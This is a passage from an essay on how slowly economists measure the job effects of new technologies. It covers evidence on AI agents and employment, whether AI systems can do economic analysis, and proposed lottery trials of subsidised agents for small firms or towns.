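People managed with electricity, cars and computers even though they were late to understand the effects of these technologies. Economists reached an influential account of how computers change jobs only in 2003, 22 years after the IBM personal computer came out, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane showed that computers replace routine work and complement work that requires judgment. The first payroll evidence on AI came quickly by comparison.

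But the harm from learning late depends on how much changes in the meantime. A three-year delay was short for a technology that took decades to spread, but agents went from a small share of OpenRouter's traffic to most of it in less than a year. Earlier delays also did harm, since many injured workers and their families received little or nothing during the decades that Ogburn described. Most societies eventually adapted, which is a reason to expect recovery from a mistake if the harm is reversible.

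### Whether AI advice catches up

AI may also get better at answering social questions. Systems already write economics papers and nearly match professional forecasters on short-range questions. Furman estimates that an AI-supported team of about ten could handle much of the analytical work of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which had roughly 35 staff when he ran it. But EconoTimes reports that he judged a paper that his own AI system wrote in about six hours to be below the standard of a mid-level journal. He also thinks AI will replace less of the work of attending meetings, testifying and persuading people.

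A better AI economist could find comparisons that people have overlooked, such as with regions where a software failure cut off access to agents for a month. But it could not recover information that nobody recorded. If two explanations predict exactly the same payroll figures, more analysis of those figures will not show which is right.

Governments could create the missing evidence. A ministry could offer subsidised AI agents to small firms by lottery, ask economists and AI systems to predict the effect on hiring, and compare the predictions with the results a year later. Such a trial would measure the effect on the firms that took part but could miss the effect on their competitors. If firms with agents take customers from firms without them, hiring could rise among the lottery's winners while total employment falls. Holding the lottery among towns instead of firms would capture more of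 this effect, because many competitors would be in the same town.
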